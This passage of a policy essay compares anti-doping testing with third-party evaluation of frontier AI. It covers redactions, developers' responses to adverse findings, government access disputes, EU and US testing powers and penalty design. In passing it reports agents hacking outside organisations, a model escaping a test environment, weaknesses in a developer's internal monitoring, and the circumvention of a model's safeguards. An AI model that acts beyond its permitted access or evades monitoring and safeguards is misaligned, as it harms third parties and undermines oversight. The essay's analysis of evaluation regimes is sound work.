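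The companies lost that veto in the early 2026 exercise. They got a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made only small edits for accuracy or to add information. The companies could still redact or anonymise non-public details about themselves. METR admits that it set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided obvious comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. It made these choices partly to protect its relationships, so readers can't be sure it would have made them otherwise.

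METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, though METR said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Outsiders would need the redacted evidence to judge which end of that range was more likely.

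Anthropic's stated reason, to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers, is legitimate. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that the report appeared as the company was preparing to go public and its chief executive was calling for slower progress. Rapid improvement might please investors but embarrass a company that had just urged restraint, so it isn't obvious which findings Anthropic would have wanted to hide.

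METR's agreement let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table of important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. This is a safeguard because readers can tell how far they are relying on METR's word. In a March 2026 review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, METR (2026) had gone further and judged Anthropic's redactions to that report by their scope, the reasons given, whether they balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether they mattered to the conclusions. An evaluator could apply the same criteria to cuts in its own reports. METR acknowledged in November that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

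Despite that worry, METR (2026) publicly concluded in May that an Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about AI research and development. Among other problems, it thought the company's staff survey was too small and badly framed to provide much evidence about risk. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. One case doesn't prove that criticism is safe, but it is good evidence that METR doesn't simply tell companies what they want to hear.

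Researchers without a formal agreement have less protection. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research* describes companies that block safety research through their terms of service or suspend the accounts of people who report flaws. A well-known evaluator that loses access can announce it and expect press coverage, but a graduate student whose account is suspended may have to change thesis topics.

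### What companies do with bad findings

A positive doping test triggers compulsory steps, and other bodies can appeal if a step is omitted. When an evaluator finds a dangerous ability or a weak safeguard in an AI model, the developer usually decides for itself what to do next.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is the broadest attempt to find out what happens after such findings. The researchers reviewed 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, as defined in developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented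 and linked to the finding.

Companies may have acted on some of the 86% of warnings, because a developer can fix a flaw quietly or without crediting the person who reported it. After METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring, for instance, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. Deciding what counts as a proportionate response also takes judgement. Even if companies had quietly fixed half of the 154 problems, 77 would remain, or 43% of all the significant ones. Because the fixes are private, nobody outside the companies can tell whether the share of warnings they ignored is near 86% or near zero.

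Governments reacted even less. The researchers documented some use in policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. They suggest formal procedures for response, verification and follow-up, like those that food, drug and transport regulators already use. The most useful small step would be to give the developer a deadline of, say, 60 days to state whether it accepts a finding, what it has changed and who has checked the change.

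### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) six days after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed evaluators. More than 100 people signed it, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. Its five conditions cover most of the weaknesses described above, and current practice only partly meets them.

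| Condition | Practice so far |
|---|---|
| Evaluators have editorial control, disclose conflicts and have no other significant business with the company | METR comes close; Accenture has other business with Anthropic |
| Companies use several evaluators, who may report disagreements | OpenAI named four and Anthropic three, but the companies chose them |
| Evaluators are open about methods, findings and terms, and can speak directly to the board; redactions protect only specific interests | METR could say that Anthropic had cut key evidence, but not what it was |
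| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including secure funding | METR's donors provide some security, but a company can still end its access |
| Access matches that of highly privileged employees | Anthropic has started to provide it; OpenAI's programme falls short, according to Mowshowitz |

The fourth condition needs the most work. The letter asks for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, but a company can retaliate more easily by not inviting the evaluator back. A two- or three-year agreement that the company could end early only for a published reason, such as a security breach, would make that harder. Testers in sport have similar protection because an athlete can't switch to a friendlier agency after a positive test.

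Some signatories run evaluation organisations and would gain work and influence if companies accepted the letter. This is a reason for someone other than evaluators to write the rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest, where Bak-Coleman found the standard weakest. The letter's conditions mostly restrict the companies that host evaluators, so the signatories' stake is no reason to reject those conditions.

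### Government evaluators and national interests

A publicly funded evaluator doesn't depend on donors who hold AI shares, but it still depends on the government. The American and British governments want to attract AI companies and also to know how dangerous those companies' models are. Neither CAISI nor the AI Security Institute has a separate board like the one that protects the Athletics Integrity Unit from the people who promote its sport.

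On 22 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with the British institute until American authorities had tested them (summarised in Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Politico's sources said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies", and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

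The story relies on unnamed sources, and neither company had confirmed it when Kelly wrote. But the official explained the request rather than denying it, which makes the report fairly strong. According to the report, the United States wanted to go first, not to shut Britain out permanently. In practice the difference may be small, because the British institute already gets so little time with a model that even a brief American review could use up all the days before a launch.

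The policy might also explain why Anthropic hadn't given the institute Mythos 5.1 earlier that month. This is only a guess, but if it is right, people who suspected the company of avoiding a tough examiner should direct some of that suspicion at the US government.

A model that is very good at hacking could be a security risk, so it is reasonable for the American government to want to review it before foreign officials get access. But Britain is a close ally, and its institute has tested American models for years and found serious weaknesses in their safeguards. If the institute has to wait until after release, customers, including criminals, may get the model before some of the people best able to find its flaws.

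Nothing public suggests that CAISI has hidden a dangerous result, so the Chinese swimmers' case is a fairer comparison than the Moscow laboratory. In the swimmers' case, a national agency examined its own country's stars, and the outside bodies that might have disagreed relied on its file. The risk would be similar if CAISI were the only government body to test American models before release, however honest its staff. In doping control, the agencies' overlapping authority partly protects against this. The British institute has no such authority, because it can test only if the company invites it, and the company can withhold the invitation at a third party's request.

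## Legal powers to test and penalties for refusal

Athletes agree to be tested as a condition of competing, so doping testers don't need an invitation. Refusing a test is an offence, and sports bodies can bar a federation or country from events if it breaks the rules. Frontier developers face something similar only in the European Union, where the Commission gained the power in August 2026 to demand access to models. Federal testing in the United States is still voluntary.

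### What an athlete agrees to

An athlete accepts the Code by joining a federation or entering an event, and can avoid testing only by leaving the sport. According to WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code and International Standards Implementation Guide*, a retired athlete who wants to return must accept the anti-doping rules and be available for testing during a waiting period, which makes it hard to leave, dope and come straight back. An athlete also commits a violation if a test finds a drug they took before joining the sport.

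The usual bans for a first violation are as follows.

| Violation | Usual ban |
|---|---|
| Steroids, EPO and similar drugs | Four years, or two if the athlete shows that it was not intentional |
| Drugs with a more likely innocent explanation | Two years, or four if the agency proves intent |
| Refusing a test or tampering with it | Four years, with reductions in some cases |
| Three whereabouts failures in twelve months | Two years, or as little as one |
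| A drug from a proven contaminated source | From a reprimand to two years |

Refusing a test costs about as much as failing one for steroids. Suppose an athlete has a probability p of testing positive, a positive test costs L and refusal costs R. Refusal pays only if:

p × L > R

When refusing a test and failing one both carry a four-year ban, refusing can't shorten an athlete's expected ban, because even an athlete certain to test positive would face the same four years. If refusal brought only a one-year ban, refusing would shorten the expected ban for any athlete with more than a one-in-four chance of testing positive.

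An athlete who doubts a tester's authority has to give the sample first and complain afterwards. In 2018 the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang argued that the officials who came to his home lacked proper credentials, and a guard broke the case around his blood sample with a hammer. The Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for eight years, then cut the ban to four years and three months after a retrial. The same rule would matter for AI, because a developer that could suspend a test by appealing would have time to change what the evaluators came to examine.

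Athletes are liable for a positive test even if they were not at fault, but the punishment still depends on fault. In an individual sport, an athlete who tests positive at an event automatically loses that result. The length of the ban depends on how the drug entered the athlete's body. The 2027 Code makes more allowance for accidents. For example, an athlete can get a shorter ban after absorbing a drug through intimate contact with another person, whereas the old rule covered only contaminated products.

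### From the Code to the UNESCO convention

The Code is a private rulebook, so governments can't sign it as sports bodies do. It has force because a sport must adopt it to be in the Olympics. The sport's international federation then imposes the Code on national federations, which impose it on athletes.

Governments joined through UNESCO's 2005 International Convention against Doping in Sport, a treaty with more than 190 member states. They commit to the Code's principles, though the Code does not bind them directly. They also agree to help with unannounced tests and to withhold public money from banned athletes. The treaty provides little power to punish a government, but the IOC accepts Olympic bids only from countries that have ratified it.

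Sport has used exclusion against whole countries. World Athletics suspended Russia's federation from 2015 to 2023, and Russian athletes could compete only as neutrals and only if they met special conditions. WADA imposed a four-year penalty on Russia in 2019 over the altered Moscow laboratory data, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport halved it. Russians still competed at the Tokyo Olympics, without their flag or anthem, and won 71 medals. Exclusion can be much milder in practice than it sounds, partly because a complete ban would also punish athletes who hadn't doped.

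The 2027 Code also makes it harder for an agency to drop a case quietly, as China's did with its 23 swimmers. According to WADA, an agency that wants to dismiss a positive test outside the normal process must notify the athlete, impose any compulsory suspension and ask an independent expert for an opinion. WADA and everyone else entitled to appeal get a copy. If the agency skips these steps and an appeal later establishes a violation, it must pay the other side's legal costs and may face penalties. AI developers could be required to get a similar outside opinion before dismissing a dangerous result. That would help with the many findings for which the Belfer Center could find no adequate public response.

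### The EU's power to demand a model

*Article 92* of the EU's AI Act currently lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose AI model on two grounds. The office can check whether the developer is complying with the Act if the documents it has requested are not enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers from the most advanced models, especially after an alert from its scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

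The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the depth of access. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access can include a model's weights, its source code and the machines that run it, as well as "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider". As written, this goes further than any access evaluators have obtained by agreement.

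The regulation also addresses problems that evaluators have met in voluntary testing. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity, so that a developer can't slow the work with low usage caps. It can make the developer switch off logs that would record the Commission's activity, which helps keep the test questions secret. The developer may object that an expert isn't independent, but can't veto the appointment. When the Commission appoints experts, it looks at their contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months, which is a short period in a field where people often move between companies and evaluators.

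A developer that intentionally or negligently fails to provide access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. If that company sees a 10% chance that a test would reveal a problem costing it €5 billion in delays, its expected loss from the test is €500 million. The maximum fine would then be enough to make the company cooperate, but a fine of €100 million would not.

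Developers know about these tests in advance, because the Commission must give its reasons and a deadline in writing. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" about the developer's internal testing. But if the access lasts for weeks and logging is off, the developer may not know which days the experts are working or what they are asking. A bigger difference from sport is that the Commission needs one of the two grounds, while doping officers can test any athlete in their jurisdiction without suspicion. This is why the officers can learn something about athletes in general from a clean record.

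The Act also may not fully cover models that customers never use. The EU is looking into the incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic agents hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act applies to a model that escapes from a test environment. If it doesn't, the EU's strongest access right would not cover some of the models that most need testing.

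### How the EU has used its powers

The European Commission's Q&A, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls technical dialogues with developers the AI Office's "first tool of choice". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Office's legal powers as a sequence that starts with requests for documents.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. In September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their incidents,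 including how many there had been and what the companies had changed. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter urging the European Council to ensure full enforcement, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines, and complaining that the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves.

Staffing may limit how often the office can test. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code call for the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, with faster hiring and better pay. The office's *Call for participants*, published by the European Commission in November 2026, invites experts to a January workshop to advise on embedded evaluations, including how long evaluators should stay, what they should see and when a company may redact their findings.

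### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Developers have a good reason to sign it because, according to the American research centre CSET, regulators presume that signatories that follow the Code are obeying the law. At a minimum, signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market.

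Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, according to the summary in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). Signatories are exempt if the model is already proven to be about as safe as another, or if they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts.

The second exception could become a loophole. A developer that offers three days of access at short notice may find that no qualified evaluator can take the job. The AI Office could prevent this by treating an effort to find an evaluator as reasonable only if the developer offered enough time and access for a proper test.

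Under the Code, evaluators are entitled to adequate access, which can include a model's internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. But the Code doesn't specify when each kind of access is necessary. Charnock and colleagues tried to fill this gap by matching their three access levels to the Code's terms. They classify question-and-answer access as today's "best practice", limited access to a model's internals (such as its word probabilities) as "the state of the art", and full access to the internals as "more innovative". This is only their proposal, so a developer could argue for a lower level.

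### What American law requires

At the federal level, CAISI tests models under agreements with developers, including new ones from May 2026. Sexton (2026) points out in *Check Before Launch* that a developer can withdraw from voluntary review at any time.

President Trump added a second route on 2 June 2026 when he signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It orders a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reports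 that the White House completed the framework in August and that it covers only hacking.

Thirty days would be much longer than most evaluators get, but it is an upper limit, so a developer that gave the government three days would also be within it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA both set the standard and judge who meets it. It recommends adding assessors from federally funded research centres, which don't depend on money from developers.

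State laws are compulsory but mostly require companies to disclose information. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. The law does not give the state the right to test models. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.0025% of annual revenue for a company that earns $40 billion a year.

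New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual audit. A yearly audit can check whether a developer follows its own procedures, but the developer may release several models between audits.

| Rules | Who can demand a test | When | Depth of access | Cost of refusal |
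|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Anti-Doping Code | Any body with authority over the athlete | Any time | Urine or blood sample | Usually a four-year ban |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The AI Office | On either of two legal grounds, after a written request | Up to employee level, including weights | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody, but signatories must arrange outside tests | Before release, with exceptions | "Appropriate" | Weaker legal protection under the Act |
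| CAISI agreements | Nobody | When the developer agrees | As agreed | No legal penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Tests of hacking ability | No legal penalty |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | No testing date | Documents and reports | No penalty for refusing a test |

The American government can block access to a model even though it can't insist on testing one. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton writes that another company had found a way around the safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the model's earlier safety evaluations. The government later lifted the restrictions without saying what had changed. In sport, a ban follows a test, a second analysis if the athlete wants one, and a hearing.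 Anthropic received its penalty without a comparable process, and the public learned little about whether the model was unusually dangerous.

### Proposals to make testing compulsory

Sexton wants every frontier model to pass a review before release in the United States. CAISI could do the reviews, but its budget is $15 million, and Sexton thinks it needs at least $100 million a year. Licensed private companies could also do them. The FRONTIER Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would have such companies check developers' safety claims. A company that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model, even during development.

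Sexton objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. The auditor has to raise an alarm only in an emergency, so a model with serious but less urgent problems could go on sale. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body with a 30-day window for testing. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, describes in detail how an industry body with legal powers could work, using FINRA, the American body that polices stockbrokers, as a model. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and a $1.3 billion budget funded by industry fees. Firms have to join, and FINRA can suspend them or bar them permanently.

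Under Thomas's plan, Congress would require frontier developers to join a similar body, built from the Frontier Model Forum. Each company would have a seat on the board alongside independent directors, and a new government agency would have the final say on rules and penalties. If a model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to submit further results before release. The body could set a minimum testing period and suspend a model that did not meet the rules. Thomas argues that companies would then no longer lose customers by testing more carefully than their rivals.

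Amodei's second essay on pacing AI, published in November 2026, goes furthest. He proposes compulsory risk assessments and outside testing, with evaluators inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A rule about training would cover models that never reach customers. It would also require the deepest access, because the government would have to know about a training run to stop it.

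### Capture, delay, leaks and foreign rivals

Regulated companies may gain control of their regulator. The private auditors would work for the companies they check, and Sexton warns that they could become rubber stamps. An industry body would have perhaps a dozen members, each very powerful. Thomas replies that companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that a dozen firms are easier to watch than 3,000. His reply is reasonable for writing rules, where developers' expertise is useful, but weaker for judging individual cases. Diack's protection of Russian runners is a good reason to keep companies out of decisions about their own models or their rivals'.

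Delay is a more practical worry, because developers release models every few months and American regulators can take years to approve a product. A fixed time limit would remove much of this risk. A 30-day review would delay each model by 30 days, but it need not reduce the number of models, since the developer could train the next one during the review. Evaluators with standing access could also finish most of the work before the review began. The law would have to specify what happens if the review isn't finished in time. Letting the release go ahead would protect developers from a slow agency but reward those that obstructed the tests, so any days lost to obstruction should be added to the limit.

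More testers also mean more people who could leak a model's secrets. The EU regulation requires experts to keep information confidential and maintain security protocols, and the American order allows for protections against misuse by insiders. A developer might also fear that the NSA, which carries out cyber operations, would keep useful attack methods found during a test. Separating the testers from the people who run those operations would help, as would limiting how long the agency could keep the results.

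Foreign rivals could gain if only American developers had to wait. Sport avoids this by applying its rules to everyone who enters a competition, and EU rules likewise cover any company that puts a model on the EU market. An American rule could cover Chinese models sold in the United States, but it couldn't stop people elsewhere from using them, and it would have little effect on weights that anyone can download. If American developers are several months ahead, a 30-day wait would use up only part of their lead. A long or open-ended review would be harder to defend.

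### What could replace exclusion from competition

An athlete who refuses testing can't compete. The closest equivalent for a developer is losing access to a large market, and the EU can already impose this. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence suggests a breach of the AI Act.

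Exclusion from the EU market could be a stronger threat than a fine. If a developer earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, losing that revenue for two months costs about 3.3% of its annual revenue, slightly more than the maximum fine. A year's exclusion would cost 20%. But European businesses would lose the model too, much as a ban on a star athlete hurts the event. The threat is most believable when customers can switch to another developer's model.

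Government purchasing is a weaker source of pressure, though a government could buy only from developers that accept outside testing without new powers over private sales. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic by May 2026 after their relationship broke down, and the company still released Fable 5 in June. The dispute wasn't about a refusal to be tested, but it suggests that a developer with enough private customers can survive losing a government customer. Purchasing rules would have more effect on a company that depended heavily on public contracts.

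Insurers could refuse to cover a developer that turned evaluators away. This works for ordinary risks that an insurer understands, but catastrophic ones are hard to price. Thomas notes that private insurers offer American nuclear plants policies of only $500 million, less than the cover for a single commercial aircraft, and that the government provides a further tier of cover. He also says cyber insurers improved their customers' security mainly by insisting on basic steps such as updating software promptly. AI insurers could similarly require a register of models or an outside test, but they couldn't be relied on to judge whether the most dangerous models were safe.

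### Strict liability for an ability or for a broken rule

Strict liability works for doping partly because athletes can usually control what enters their bodies, and the list of banned substances is public. Developers often don't know what a model can do until someone tests it. If a high score on a hacking test automatically brought a fine, developers would have a reason to test less thoroughly and to keep skilled evaluators away.

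Sport treats lost results separately from bans, which suggests a better rule. An athlete who took a drug by accident still loses the result, because the race was unfair whoever was to blame. Similarly, a dangerous finding could automatically lead to tighter safeguards or a short delay even if the developer had done nothing wrong, because customers face the same danger either way. A fine would require fault, such as ignoring an earlier warning or hiding a test result.

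Strict liability suits the duties that make testing possible. A developer can control whether it opens access by the deadline, supplies the right checkpoint and lists every large training run. If an evaluator had to prove that a wrong checkpoint was deliberate, the developer could nearly always call it a mistake. Under the EU's less strict rule, the Commission must show at least negligence before it can fine a company for failing to provide access. A small automatic penalty for any failure, with a large fine only for negligent or deliberate ones, would give developers a reason to prevent mistakes without ruining a company over a minor error such as a misnamed file.
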